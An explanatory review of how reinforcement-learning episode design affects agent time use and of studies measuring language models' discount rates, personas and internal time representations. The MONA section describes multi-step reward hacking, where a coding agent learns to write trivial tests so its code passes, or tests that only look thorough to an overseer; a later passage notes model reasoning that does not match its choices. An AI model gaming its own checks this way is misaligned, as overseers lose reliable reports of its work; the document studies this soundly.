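The model trained at the full turn limit beat the original on every task when it had all its turns, but on none when it had a quarter of them. Some grid puzzles and tool-call tasks are impossible in so few turns, but a model could in principle solve any of the programming tasks with its first submission. The trained model still scored almost five points below the original on the programming tasks, and the gap was 11 points for the model with 8 billion parameters.

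Zhu and colleagues then compared single actions. They put both models in the same mid-task situations and sampled 16 next actions from each. The trained model's actions were better in only 46.8% of the programming situations and 42.8% of the grid situations. The grid measure slightly penalizes slow but successful routes, because it discounts the value of reaching the goal by a factor of 0.95 per move. The programming measure, the share of tests the code passes, has no discount and gives a similar result.

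The pattern reversed after a mistake. The researchers created mistakes by moving the agent away from its goal in the grid, or by having a small model damage its code. The trained model then chose the better action in 65.7% of the grid cases and 67.3% of the programming cases. It went on to solve 51.3% of the damaged grid runs and 38.5% of the damaged programs, while the original model solved 38.6% and 22.9%. The trained model also corrected 41.4% of real tool-call errors on its next action, compared with 27.2% for the original.

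An undiscounted terminal reward could produce this pattern, because a program that works on the eighth turn scores as much as one that works on the first. Suppose a careful approach solves a task 50% of the time on the first turn and 60% within ten turns, while a rough draft followed by repairs solves it 20% of the time on the first turn and 70% within ten. If every run allows ten turns, training favours the rough draft. If half the runs allow only one turn, training favours the careful approach, which succeeds 55% of the time overall, compared with 45% for the rough draft. An agent given its turn limit in advance can reach 60% by working carefully in short runs and drafting roughly in long ones.

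Zhu and colleagues tested a very similar method called BudgetMix. For each task, it picks a random limit from 10%, 20% and so on up to 100% of the full number of turns, and states the limit in the prompt. A run that exceeds its limit scores zero. When allowed a quarter of the turns, models trained with BudgetMix had success rates 7.5 points higher than models trained at the full limit, on average across the models, tasks and algorithms tested. When allowed all the turns, they did about as well or slightly better.

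This is fairly strong evidence that episode design affects how an agent uses its time, because the two training methods differed only in their turn limits. The agents trained with BudgetMix learned to use a short run better, and those trained with GRPO did so without a discount or a penalty for each turn.

### What changes along with the turn limit

A higher turn limit also changes which questions a model learns from. Suppose a question takes at least eight searches to answer. With a limit of five, every attempt scores zero, and the model learns nothing from the question because GRPO needs scores that differ within a group. With a limit of ten, some attempts succeed and the model can learn from it. The agent with the higher limit has in effect trained on harder questions, so if it later searches for longer, the harder questions may be the reason.

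Skill is another confound, because an agent that can repair its mistakes has more useful things to do on its fortieth turn than one that can't. Xi and colleagues also found that every model they tested, trained or not, did better with more turns at test time. A model can therefore benefit from extra turns without having become more patient.

To find the source of the improvement, Zhu and colleagues examined runs on Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks. They scored each action by its probability under the original model, with higher scores for less probable actions. The trained model's actions averaged 12.2 and the original model's 10.3, with a large overlap. Whole runs differed much more. The log of the ratio between a run's probability under the trained model and under the original reached about 228 for the trained model's successful runs, but only 26 for the original's. The gap was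 still large among runs of similar length. Training seems to have made the model much more reliable at combining familiar steps into long sequences, which doesn't require a new goal.

None of these experiments measured goal horizon. An agent that makes 70 moves to reach a square on a grid is still aiming at a result within the episode. A better test would let the agent finish its task with 30 turns to spare and give it a chance to do something useful for a later user. If agents trained with higher limits took that chance more often but were no better at the task, longer episodes would be a plausible cause.

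### Charging for length

A designer can also put a price on time directly, by subtracting a small cost for every token:

R = s − cT

Here s is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, T is the number of tokens and c is the penalty per token. If c is 0.0001, another 1,000 tokens of checking lowers the reward by 0.1, so the checking is worthwhile only if it raises the chance of a right answer by more than 10 percentage points. A penalty per turn or per tool call works the same way, and a bonus for length has the opposite effect. *Fast-Slow Thinking GRPO for Large Vision-Language Model Reasoning* (2025) notes that explicit rewards of this kind can directly control response length.

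A per-token penalty and a discount both discourage length, but they affect hard problems differently. Suppose a model has a 2% chance of solving a problem with 3,000 tokens of work. With a penalty of c = 0.0001 per token, its expected score is 0.02 − 0.3, or −0.28, so giving up at once is better. With a discount factor of 0.9999 and no per-token penalty, its expected score is about 0.015, so trying is still better than giving up. A per-token penalty can therefore teach a model to abandon hard problems, which a user might see as impatience.

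Once a model reliably solves a problem, even a tiny per-token penalty c can push it towards shorter answers as strongly as a larger one would. This is because GRPO subtracts the group's average score from each score and then divides by the standard deviation, a measure of how far the scores spread. Suppose a group consists of two right answers, one of 900 tokens and one of 1,100. At c = 0.0001 they score 0.91 and 0.89. The average is 0.90 and the standard deviation is 0.01, so the advantages are +1 and −1. If c were ten times smaller, the advantages would be the same.

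### How GRPO can favour long wrong answers

The original GRPO objective also divides each response's contribution by its length in tokens. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) point out in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* that this favours short answers when they are right and long answers when they are wrong.

For example, suppose a model answers a question in one of three ways, and its first token determines which. It gives a wrong answer of 100 tokens 40% of the time, a wrong answer of 1,000 tokens another 40%, and a right answer of 400 tokens the remaining 20%. Right answers score 1 and wrong ones 0, so the average score is 0.2. Subtracting that average gives an advantage of 0.8 for the right answer and −0.2 for each wrong one.

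As in the earlier logit example, the push on each answer is its current probability times the difference between its credit and the average credit. With division by length, an answer's credit is its advantage divided by its length; otherwise, it is the advantage divided by a constant, here 1,000. The last two columns are in thousandths.

| Answer | Starting share | Advantage ÷ own length | Push with division by length | Push without it |
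|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right, 400 tokens | 20% | 0.0020 | +0.50 | +0.16 |
| Wrong, 100 tokens | 40% | −0.0020 | −0.61 | −0.08 |
| Wrong, 1,000 tokens | 40% | −0.0002 | +0.11 | −0.08 |

Without the division, both wrong answers become less likely at the same rate. With it, the long wrong answer becomes more likely, even though it scores zero. Training penalizes the short wrong answer so heavily that some of its probability moves to the long one. The gain is temporary in this example, because the long answer loses ground to the right one once the short wrong answer has nearly disappeared. (The division by the standard deviation would multiply every push in the fourth column by the same factor, so it doesn't affect the comparison.)

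Liu and colleagues removed both divisions and called the result Dr. GRPO. They compared it with GRPO on Qwen2.5 1.5B, using competition maths questions, right-or-wrong scores and no KL penalty. Responses grew longer under both methods as the reward rose, but only GRPO's kept growing after the reward had mostly stopped improving. Wrong answers to the test questions were also much shorter under Dr. GRPO. So some of the growth in length seems to accompany real improvement, while some comes from GRPO's formula.

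The same division appears in PPO software, although PPO's formula doesn't include it. Liu and colleagues found it in all five open-source implementations they checked. One belonged to Open-Reasoner-Zero, the undiscounted recipe whose responses grew longer as its scores improved, so the division may have contributed to that growth.

Researchers disagree about how much the bias matters. *Length-Unbiased Sequence Policy Optimization* (2026) argues that the effects of right and wrong answers generally balance in GRPO, so the bias doesn't affect training very much. It finds a larger effect in GSPO, a related algorithm that uses the probability of the whole response. But the balance should depend on how often the model is right, and the same paper predicts that high accuracy will shorten responses and low accuracy will lengthen them. Samineni and colleagues found that a simpler training method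 produced longer outputs when it used both right and wrong answers than when it used only right ones. *Dissecting Long-Chain-of-Thought Reasoning Models* (2025) likewise describes training only on wrong answers as encouraging longer outputs.

The difficulty of the training questions therefore matters too. *Fast-Slow Thinking GRPO* points out that the model gives more wrong answers on a hard set, and that the division pushes it towards longer responses until it can solve most of the questions. Two models trained with the same discount, reward and token limit could end up with different length preferences just because one was trained on harder questions.

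Some habits that make responses long appear before reinforcement learning. Liu and colleagues gave 500 maths questions to DeepSeek-V3-Base, the pretrained model from which DeepSeek made its reasoning model R1-Zero. The base model already wrote words like "wait" and went back to check its work. R1-Zero did this more often, but responses with more self-checking were not necessarily more accurate.

### Foresight that comes from the reward

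Reward structure can also make an agent act with the future in mind when its training looks only one step ahead. *MONA* (2025), short for myopic optimization with non-myopic approval, proposes a method that does this deliberately. In ordinary undiscounted training, an action gets credit for its own reward and every later one. Under MONA, it gets credit only for its immediate reward r_t plus an approval score a_t:

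r_t + a_t

The approval score is an overseer's estimate of how much the action improves the prospects for the rest of the run. Earlier actions get no credit for later rewards, so each step is optimized as if γ were 0 between steps. Training accounts for an action's later effects only through the overseer's estimate.

Suppose a coding agent writes a set of tests in its first turn and a program in its second. Its final score is the share of its own tests that the program passes, which is 1 if the tests are trivial and 0.7 if they are thorough. Ordinary training at γ = 1 credits the first turn with the final score, so the agent learns to write trivial tests. Under MONA, the overseer scores the tests before the agent writes the program, giving thorough tests 0.9 and trivial ones 0.2. The agent learns to write thorough tests, the more far-sighted choice, even though its training horizon is one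 turn rather than two.

*MONA* aims to prevent this kind of multi-step reward hacking, where an agent sets up an undeserved reward over several actions. The agent gets no extra approval for a scheme that the overseer can't understand, so it has no reason to follow one. It could still fool the overseer in a single step by writing tests that only look thorough. *MONA* treats that as the easier problem.

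An agent that relies on an overseer's approval will miss good plans the overseer doesn't recognize. Suppose an odd-looking set of changes in the first turn would raise the final score from 0.7 to 0.95, but the overseer gives it 0.3 and a routine first step 0.6. With ordinary training, the agent could discover the odd plan by trial and error, while MONA would train the agent away from it. Developers can adjust how much of an agent's foresight comes from approval and how much from optimizing over later rewards. With more optimization over later rewards, the agent can find plans that the overseer would have missed, including harmful ones.

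## Questionnaires on money now and money later

Language models readily choose between a smaller sum today and a larger one later, even though a per-token discount in training favours neither date. Since 2023, several research groups have estimated discount rates from these choices. In their estimates, models range from much less patient than people to much more patient, and two methods can give different results for the same model.

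### From choices to a rate

A single choice only sets a limit on k. If a model takes $100 in 30 days over $80 today, it values the later sum at more than $80. Its k must then be below the value at which V = A/(1 + kD) makes the two options equal:

k = (A/S − 1)/D = (100/80 − 1)/30 ≈ 0.0083

S is the sum offered today. If the same model prefers $90 today to the $100, its k must also be above (100/90 − 1)/30, or 0.0037. A questionnaire repeats this with many sums and delays, and researchers look for the k that agrees with the most answers. The model's consistency is the share of answers that agree with this k.

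At a k of 0.0016, which recurs for recent models, $100 in 30 days is worth about $95 today, compared with about $72 at the human value of 0.013.

Some studies instead report a constant annual interest rate, which assumes that discounting is not hyperbolic.

### Estimates from 2023 to 2026

Early estimates made models look very impatient. In *Can LLMs Capture Human Preferences?*, Goli and Singh (2023) told OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to act as survey participants paid in tokens, an imaginary currency. The models chose between 1,000 tokens in a month and a larger number one to 36 months after that, at interest rates from 5% to 200% a year. GPT-3.5 chose to wait 22% of the time and GPT-4 16%. GPT-3.5 was about as likely to wait at 5% as at 200%, so no discount rate describes its choices. GPT-4 did respond to the interest rate, but its estimated discount rate was above 100% a year in all 22 languages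 tested. When the researchers asked in English about dollars, the rate was 119%, compared with 4% to 30% in similar studies of people.

*Utility Engineering* obtained GPT-4o's hyperbolic curve by offering the model $1,000 now or a later sum of $500 to $30,000, and estimating for each delay the later sum that it would choose half the time. A constant discount rate fitted these sums badly. The two curves can differ a great deal. If $1,000 now is worth $2,000 in a year, it is worth $32,000 in five years at a constant rate, because the sum doubles every year, but only $6,000 under the hyperbolic formula.

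The hyperbolic fit also improved with model size. However, the main analysis left out models whose answers gave no consistent curve, so the result describes only models that discount consistently and gives little information about how many do.

In *EconEvals*, Fish, Shephard and colleagues (2026) asked 16 models to choose for a user between $100 right now and a larger sum in one month, six months, one year or five years. The one-year offers ranged from $101 to $120 in $1 steps. They asked each question 20 times, half of them with the options reversed, and found the annual interest rate between 0 and 20% that best matched the choices. A model's reliability score is 1 if it switched from "now" to "later" exactly where that rate predicts, and would be about 0.5 if it chose at random.

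| Model | Implied annual rate | Reliability |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 11.4% | 0.80 |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 6.8% | 0.91 |
| Claude 4.5 Opus | 5.3% | 0.95 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 7.4% | 0.75 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 5.4% | 0.95 |
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 11.3% | 0.84 |
| GPT-4o | 6.7% | 0.87 |
| GPT-4.1 | 4.1% | 0.94 |
| o4-mini | 3.9% | 0.94 |
| GPT-5 | 4.9% | 0.98 |
| Grok 3 Beta | 5.9% | 0.88 |

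Claude 3.5 Sonnet needed about $112 in a year to give up $100 now, and Claude 4.5 Sonnet about $107. Newer models generally gave more reliable answers but were not always more patient. Google's Gemini 3 Pro Preview had almost the same discount rate as Claude 3.5 Sonnet and was less patient than both older Gemini models in the table.

In June 2026, Rios-Sialer and colleagues published results from a standard psychological questionnaire with 27 choices. Qwen3-4B had a k of 0.0025, and Qwen3-8B, Claude and Gemini each had a k of 0.0016. The k for human controls was 0.013, five to eight times higher. Between 89 and 93% of each model's answers were consistent with its k, compared with 96% for people. The identical values for three models are not very surprising, because 27 questions can distinguish only a limited number of values.

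The next table converts these estimates to a common measure, the sum in 30 days that is worth $100 today.

| Who answered | Estimate | Sum in 30 days |
|---|---|---|
| People in the dollar studies cited by Goli and Singh | 4–30% a year | $100.32–$102.18 |
| 16 models, Fish and colleagues | 3.8–11.4% a year | $100.31–$100.94 |
| Qwen3-8B, Claude and Gemini, Rios-Sialer and colleagues | k = 0.0016 | $104.80 |
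| GPT-4, Goli and Singh | 119% a year | $106.65 |
| Qwen3-4B, Rios-Sialer and colleagues | k = 0.0025 | $107.50 |
| Human controls, Rios-Sialer and colleagues | k = 0.013 | $139.00 |

Much of the apparent change from impatient to patient models comes from the choice of human benchmark. GPT-4 looked impatient in 2023 next to people who wanted at most $102.18, but it would look patient next to the human controls in the 2026 comparison, who wanted $139. The range of offers also matters, and a comparison between models and people means little unless both answer the same questions. Fish and colleagues never offered more than $105 for a one-month wait, so their test could not have measured impatience as strong as that of the 2026 controls.

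### A second method, a different answer

Rios-Sialer and colleagues also tested the two Qwen models by keeping today's sum fixed and varying the later one, up to 20 times today's sum, to find where the answer flipped from "now" to "later". The median k was 0.018 for Qwen3-4B and 0.057 for Qwen3-8B, so by this measure both models are less patient than the human controls. Qwen3-8B values $100 in 30 days at $95 according to the questionnaire, but at $37 according to the flip points.

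Neither figure is obviously the right one. The search found a flip point for 26 of the 27 questions with Qwen3-4B but only eight with Qwen3-8B, so the larger model's median is based on fewer than a third of the questions. Some refusals to wait were extreme. When the researchers told Qwen3-4B to reason before answering, it chose $31 today over $85 in a week and mentioned inflation. It still chose the $31 when the later sum was $620.

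### Choices that ignore a deadline

A model's discount rate means little if its choices don't depend on timing. To test whether they do, Rios-Sialer and colleagues gave 30 models a choice between an investment that pays $20,000 in six months and one that pays $100,000, $300,000 or $500,000 in ten years. Some prompts added a deadline of one to five years. Only the first investment can pay out by then, so patient and impatient investors should both take it.

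Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507, the model the paper studies most closely, chose the ten-year investment 47 to 53% of the time. This near-even split came from the order in which the options appeared, not from indifference between them. The size of the later payout made almost no difference. Without a deadline, the model usually kept its choice when the order changed, so a stable answer to one version of a question does not show that a model is reasoning about time.

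Only the Claude family, Gemini 2.5 Pro, and OpenAI's o3, GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.4 Mini chose correctly 95 to 100% of the time. The smaller Claude models used a simple either-or rule that failed when the deadline was further away. The test measures competence, not patience, but if a model fails it, there is little reason to think its other choices reflect a considered attitude to delay.

### Missing or reversed discounting

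Discounting implies that a longer wait requires a larger premium. Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2026), in *Sparks of Rationality*, checked this in open models from the Qwen3, Llama 3.1 and Olmo 3 families, with most delays between one week and six months. They modelled the probability of choosing the later payment as

P = σ(b₀ + b_d d + b_r r)

Here d is the extra delay in days, r is the premium for waiting, and σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. P is 50% when the expression in brackets is zero. Suppose b₀ is −2, b_d is −0.02 and b_r is 0.05 per percentage point. The premium at which P is 50% is then 52% for a 30-day delay and 76% for a 90-day delay. If b_d is +0.02 instead, that premium is 28% for 30 days and 4% for 90 days.

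Qwen3-4B showed this reversed pattern even when it could reason before answering. Most of the other models, including some that reason, also did not discount in an orderly way. The clearest exception was Qwen3-8B. Its premiums were larger for longer delays whether or not it reasoned first, although reasoning changed their size.

These results can coexist with the high consistency scores from the 27-question test, because a k can fit the answers of a model that ignores delay. Take a model that waits whenever the premium is at least 20%, with these three offers:

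| Today | Later | k at which they are equal | Model's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| $50 | $100 in 10 days | 0.1 | Later |
| $80 | $100 in 50 days | 0.005 | Later |
| $95 | $100 in 100 days | 0.0005 | Today |

Any k between about 0.0005 and 0.005 agrees with all three choices, and the midpoint on a logarithmic scale is 0.0016. A fourth question, offering $80 today or $100 in 500 days, would distinguish this model from someone with a k of 0.0016. That person would value the later payment at $56 and take the $80, but the model would still wait. A low k with high consistency is therefore not enough to rule out that Claude or Gemini ignores delay, though the example does not show that either does.

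### Option order and wording

Models often favour an option because of its position. *Utility Engineering* asks each question in both orders and pools the answers. This removes the bias from the average, but it also makes a model that always picks the first option appear indifferent between the two. In a test of rationality, Tak and colleagues count the same behaviour as a failure. One of their questions offers $100 today or $105 tomorrow, and a model passes only if it gives the same answer in both orders.

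The effect of wording depends on which details change. Fish and colleagues gave six models the same prompt with 36 different user names. The choice of model explained 97.9% of the variation in implied rates, and the name had no significant effect. This is good evidence against sensitivity to trivial details, but it doesn't show how the models respond to details that affect whether waiting is sensible.

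Changing the prompt's language or instructions had much larger effects in the 2023 study. GPT-3.5 chose the later payment 37.2% of the time in Malay and 6.6% in Russian. GPT-4 chose it 34.5% of the time when the prompt told it to think step by step and explain its decision, and 16% of the time without those instructions.

### What an answer means

Each study gave the model a different role. Goli and Singh treated it as a survey participant, *Utility Engineering* asked it which state of the world it would prefer, and Fish and colleagues had it "making a choice for a user". A model that answers "later" could be expressing its own preference, giving advice, calculating with market interest rates or imitating a person filling in a survey.

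GPT-4o's results suggest that the role or some other feature of the prompt matters. Fish and colleagues fitted its choices fairly well with a single annual rate of 6.7%. At such a low rate, the constant-rate and hyperbolic curves are hard to tell apart. If they agree at one year, $1,000 now is worth as much as $1,398 in five years on the constant-rate curve and $1,346 on the hyperbolic one. *Utility Engineering* found a clear difference between the curves, so GPT-4o probably discounted much more steeply in that study. The role may not account for the whole difference in steepness, because *Utility Engineering* also asked for a single letter, while Fish and colleagues asked for an explanation.

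The models plausibly calculated many of their *EconEvals* answers from interest rates. A man who can save and borrow at 5% should choose $108 in a year over $100 now, however impatient he is. If he wants money today, he can borrow $100 and repay $105 when the $108 arrives, so his choice doesn't show how patient he is. Fourteen of the 16 models had implied rates between 3.8 and 7.5%, similar to ordinary returns on savings and investments. Models can also apply a rate they are given. When the prompt specified the user's interest rate, each of the 15 models tested made the matching choice at least 94% of the time on average.

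Some answers look more like practical advice. Gemini 3 Pro Preview was especially impatient over one month, where at most $5 was at stake. Fish and colleagues note that this would make sense if the model expected waiting to inconvenience the user. Similarly, a person can advise a friend not to bother with an extra dollar next month without being impatient.

The 27-question test gave values of k far below the human value, which suggests that models aren't simply imitating people answering surveys. They may instead be imitating people who write about money. In *What Do LLMs Want?*, Cook, Kazinnik and colleagues (2026) warn that a model trained on economics texts may recognize a familiar problem and answer like an economics student, and they report finding references to this literature in the reasoning of recent models.

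Cook and colleagues also used an indirect measure of patience, a simulated job search in which the model accepts or rejects wage offers. Suppose an unemployed worker receives one offer a week, either $500 or $1,000 a week for life, with equal probability, and earns nothing while she waits. If she values next week's money at a fraction b of this week's, accepting $500 is worth 500/(1 − b). Holding out for $1,000 has a value W that satisfies

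W = b[0.5 × 1,000/(1 − b) + 0.5W]

The two are equal when b is 2/3, so a worker who accepts $500 has a b below 2/3 and one who refuses it has a b above 2/3, although nobody has asked her to compare two dates. The researchers report stable discounting under tightly controlled prompts, but consistent preferences explained the models' choices less well than they explained their choices in simple games about dividing money. If a model's patience were a fixed trait, it should carry over more easily to a task like this.

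*Utility Engineering* argues that large models do have preferences in a meaningful sense. In the largest ones, fewer than 1% of sampled sets of three outcomes formed a cycle, where a model prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. When asked open-ended questions, such as which painting to save from a fire, these models named their highest-valued outcome more than 60% of the time. This is reasonable evidence that the values behind their forced choices also influence other answers. But choosing a painting involves no delay, so this result only indirectly supports the discount curve.

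Cook and colleagues take the weaker position that language models do not actually want anything, but that training gives them tendencies similar to preferences. The evidence on discounting fits this view better. For the recent large models, an implied discount rate usefully summarizes how a model will choose in prompts of a certain kind, which matters to anyone who lets it make financial decisions. The conflicting results for the Qwen models are a reason not to treat this rate as a general level of patience.

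### Why the cause remains unclear

Even if a model's discount rate were perfectly stable, we could not tell from the rate alone where it came from. The implied rate fell by 4.6 percentage points between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 4.5 Sonnet, but the two models may differ in size, pretraining text, episode length and what graders rewarded. Longer episodes might have made the newer model more patient in general, its pretraining text might have included more financial advice, or graders might have given higher scores to prudent answers. Each would lower the rate, so the fall is not evidence for one explanation over the others.

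Comparisons between other models have the same problem. OpenAI's o4-mini is a reasoning model and GPT-4.1 is not, yet their implied rates are 3.9% and 4.1%. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro Preview are both reasoning models, yet their rates are 5.4% and 11.3%. Both comparisons are slight evidence against the idea that training on long reasoning produces patience. But these models may also differ in many other ways, and one difference could hide the effect of another.

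The similarities between models are also hard to explain. *Utility Engineering* finds that models' values in general become more alike as the models grow, and hypothesizes that the likely reason is overlapping pretraining data. Larger models may also go through more similar fine-tuning, with graders who reward the same kinds of answers.

Differences between languages are more informative, because the model's weights stay the same. Goli and Singh compared languages such as English, which normally mark the future with words like "will", with languages such as German, which often use the present tense. Earlier research had found that speakers of languages like German save and plan more. GPT-4 was also somewhat more patient in those languages, with an estimated discount rate of 172 to 195% a year, compared with 195 to 221% in languages like English. This would fit with the model having absorbed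 attitudes to time from text in each language. But the evidence is weak, because the ranges overlapped when GPT-4 explained its choices, and the ranking of individual languages changed between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. The pattern also would not show whether the attitudes came from pretraining or from later examples and ratings.

Cook and colleagues' sample includes Microsoft's Phi 4 Reasoning and Phi 4 Reasoning Plus, a promising pair for comparing time preference before and after reinforcement learning. Microsoft used reinforcement learning to improve the second model's mathematics. Researchers would have to use the same method for both models, since a change of method alone raised the estimated k of Qwen3-4B about sevenfold.

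## Fine-tuning stages, personas and steering

Researchers learn more by changing one thing about a single model, such as a stage of its training, the character in its prompt or its internal activity as it answers, than by comparing different finished models.

### Before and after fine-tuning

In late 2022, Evan R. Murphy and Megan Kinniment compared four base GPT-3 models with their InstructGPT versions to look for planning over tokens rather than dates. They called a language model myopic if it chooses each token only to make that token as good as possible, and non-myopic if it will accept a worse next token to get a better text overall. They expected fine-tuning on whole responses to make models less myopic, because the feedback on a response depends on every token in it.

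The prompts told the model to pick at random between two answers, one a string of insults and conspiracy theories and the other a friendly offer of help. Each answer was labeled with a letter, and the researchers measured the probability of each letter as the next token. The letters themselves are harmless, so a model that gave the toxic answer's letter a lower probability seemed to be anticipating the text that would follow.

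Across 1,088 of these prompts, the base models showed almost no preference on average, while three of the four fine-tuned models clearly favoured the helpful answer. On 1,122 control prompts, where both answers were toxic or both were helpful, the fine-tuned models split almost evenly. The prompts combined about 32 pairs of answers with about 25 templates, so they provide weaker evidence than a thousand independent questions would.

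Fine-tuning had an effect, but it may not have been on foresight. Murphy and Kinniment later realized that a model could simply have learned to avoid any letter printed next to toxic text. They designed a follow-up in which the prompt implied that the model would go on to repeat the whole answer. They would count a model as non-myopic if it avoided the toxic answer more strongly in that case. The follow-up was still under way when they published.

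Most of the fine-tuned models had also never been trained with reinforcement learning. OpenAI had trained them to imitate human demonstrations and the model outputs that raters scored 7 out of 7. The test is therefore weak evidence about undiscounted reinforcement learning. It has no bearing on stated time preference, because anything the model might have anticipated was within a single reply.

In 2026, Rios-Sialer and colleagues gave their investment question, which does involve dates, to two versions of Qwen3-4B with different post-training (the stages after pretraining). The original can answer directly or reason first, while the later version, Instruct-2507, only answers directly. The table shows how often each version chose the investment that pays out in ten years over the one that pays out in six months.

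| Deadline in the prompt | Qwen3-4B, answering directly | Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99% | 96% |
| 3 months | 34% | 8% |
| 6 months | 14% | 0% |
| 1 year | 55% | 47% |
| 2 years | 82% | 50% |
| 5 years | 92% | 53% |
| 10 years | 100% | 100% |

With a deadline of one to five years, only the six-month investment can pay out in time, yet the original version chose the ten-year investment more often as the deadline grew. It may have treated a longer deadline as a hint to think long-term. The later version's choices depended mostly on the order of the options.

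Without a deadline, the two versions made almost the same choice. This doesn't show that their default preference came from pretraining and survived both kinds of post-training, because the question is too easy. Even the smallest ten-year payout, $100,000 against $20,000 in six months, amounts to a return of about 18% a year, so a model that discounted at 5% and one that discounted at 15% would both wait. Neither version is the pretrained base model, so the comparison shows what happens when developers change post-training, not when they add it.

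Fine-tuning can give a model an economic preference when it is designed to do so. In *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, Buchanan and Foster (2026) fine-tuned an open model towards preset levels of risk tolerance, and its choices closely matched those levels.

### Instructions and roles

A prompt can change a model's behavior without changing its weights. In *Temporal Preferences in Language Models for Long-Horizon Assistance*, Mazyaki, Naghizadeh and colleagues tested how far prompts could shift the choices of 12 models. Each question offered 20 cents in four weeks or another sum in one week. The one-week sum started at 20 cents and fell by a cent per question, to 13 cents in the eighth. The model had to give the number of the first question where it would choose the four-week option.

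If a model first chooses the later 20 cents when the earlier option is 19 cents, its choice implies that the 20 cents keep at least 95% of their value over the extra three weeks. The researchers converted each switching point into such a fraction, between 0.62 and 0.95. They call this fraction a discount factor, but they estimated it from answers about money, and it is unrelated to the γ used in training.

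They then told each model to be future-oriented or present-oriented and compared the average fractions. The largest possible difference was 0.33, and only DeepSeek-Reasoner and xAI's Grok-3-mini came near it. GPT-4o became less patient when told to be future-oriented. Grok-3 and Google's Gemma gave identical answers in every trial, while a small Llama model's answers varied widely.

Both successful models reason before they answer, which Mazyaki and colleagues see as the likely reason for their success. The answer format may explain much of the gap, because the prompt allowed only a single number as the reply. A reasoning model could work through all eight questions before replying, while the other models had to find the switching point in one step. The other models' failure therefore seems to reflect trouble with the task more than a fixed level of patience.

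Telling a model to be future-oriented nearly tells it which answer to give. Assigning it a role is a better test, because the model has to work out how patient the character would be. DeepSeek-Reasoner and Grok-3-mini became more patient when playing a finance minister and less patient when playing a person living through a national disaster, with scarce resources and an uncertain future. Whether the character was in Iran, the United States or Europe made no difference in any of the models.

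When prompted to act as an AI agent, these two models also made patient choices. Mazyaki and colleagues conclude that models which understand time orientation adopt a future orientation for themselves. But the models may have been playing the role of an AI, just as they played a minister, and human writing often depicts AIs as calculating and unhurried.

The questionnaire measures patience only coarsely. The most patient pattern it can distinguish from indifference to delay is waiting as soon as the alternative falls to 19 cents, which fits any annual interest rate up to about 140%. A minister who discounts at 5% a year would therefore give the same answer as one who discounts at 100%. The results are much better evidence of whether a role makes these models more or less patient than of how large the change is.

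### Playing a heroin user

Using a 27-choice questionnaire, Kirby, Petry and Bickel found in 1999 that heroin patients discount the future about twice as steeply as other people. Rios-Sialer and colleagues gave the same questionnaire to two Qwen3 models, once without a persona and once with the persona of a heroin user.

| Who answered | k | Value today of $100 in 30 days |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 0.0025 | $93 |
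| Qwen3-4B as a heroin user | 0.0041 | $89 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.0016 | $95 |
| Qwen3-8B as a heroin user | 0.0025 | $93 |
| Human controls | 0.013 | $72 |
| Heroin patients | 0.025 | $57 |

The heroin-user persona multiplied k by about 1.6 in both models, not far from the ratio of 1.9 between human heroin users and controls. But even with the persona, both models were several times more patient than the human controls. They seem to have learned that heroin users are more impatient than other people without reproducing how impatient people are on this questionnaire.

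The effect is also modest compared with the differences between models. Qwen3-8B playing a heroin user had the same k as Qwen3-4B with no persona. A few changed answers among the 27 questions could produce a shift of this size.

The second method, which raises the later sum until the model's answer flips, gave a less clear result. The table shows the median k and, in brackets, the number of questions that had a flip point.

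| Model and response style | No persona | Heroin user |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, answering directly | 0.018 (26) | 0.033 (24) |
| Qwen3-4B, reasoning first | 0.037 (10) | 0.117 (3) |
| Qwen3-8B, answering directly | 0.057 (8) | 0.002 (9) |
| Qwen3-8B, reasoning first | 0.046 (12) | 0.012 (13) |

By this measure, the persona made Qwen3-4B less patient and Qwen3-8B more patient. The medians are based on different sets of questions, so the exact ratios mean little. The written reasoning suggests why the directions differ. Qwen3-4B answered as someone who needed money immediately, and chose $20 today even over $400 in a week. Qwen3-8B often answered as someone in treatment. One answer read, "Delaying gratification might help me stay focused on my recovery." When Qwen3-8B reasoned before answering, it chose to wait in 22 of the 27 original questions.

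Qwen3-8B chose $54 in 117 days over $54 immediately. Patience cannot explain this choice, because waiting brought no extra money. The model treated waiting itself as good for the character. Human writing about heroin includes both desperate users and recovering patients, so the same short label can evoke characters with opposite attitudes to delay.

However, the models' reasoning is an unreliable guide to their choices. In the same role, Qwen3-4B wrote that it would prefer $14 today and then answered "later". Offered $47 today or a sum in 160 days, it refused $924 and accepted $925, though it gave almost the same argument for taking the money now both times. That single switch gives a k of 0.117, the persona's median in the table. Much of the models' talk about recovery or urgent needs may likewise be a justification that had little influence on the answer.

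These experiments show that a model can act on several different time preferences, and that one sentence in the prompt is sometimes enough to switch between them. They don't show which stage of training set the model's default. The model could have learned all of these preferences at one stage, and a different stage could have made one of them the default.

### Where Qwen3-4B represents time

Rios-Sialer and colleagues also examined the internal workings of Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507. The model has 36 layers, and at each layer it represents every token as a list of 2,560 numbers, called activations. In each layer, attention updates the list with information from other tokens, and then a small network called an MLP updates it by processing each token separately.

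The researchers first trained probes, simple classifiers that predict from the model's activations whether a text takes a short-term or a long-term view. The examples contained no explicit words about time, so the probes could not rely on words such as "tomorrow" or "decade". The best probe, at layer 26, was right 99.2% of the time. This shows that the information is present at that layer, but not that the model uses it.

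The researchers used activation patching to find out what information the model uses to choose. They ran the model on two prompts that led to different choices, copied one component's activations from the first run into the second, and checked whether the choice changed. Suppose the first prompt has an eight-month deadline and the second has none. If copying the attention output at layer 24 changes the second run's choice to match the first, that component carries information that affects the choice.

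Patching had the largest effects on attention at layers 24 and 21 and on the MLPs at layers 35 and 31. The probes, patching and two faster methods that estimate patching effects from gradients all pointed to layers 17 to 35. This agreement is reassuring, but the range covers more than half the network. Some of these layers also carry information about more than time, since probes on them could detect with about 95% accuracy whether a chain of mathematical reasoning contained errors.

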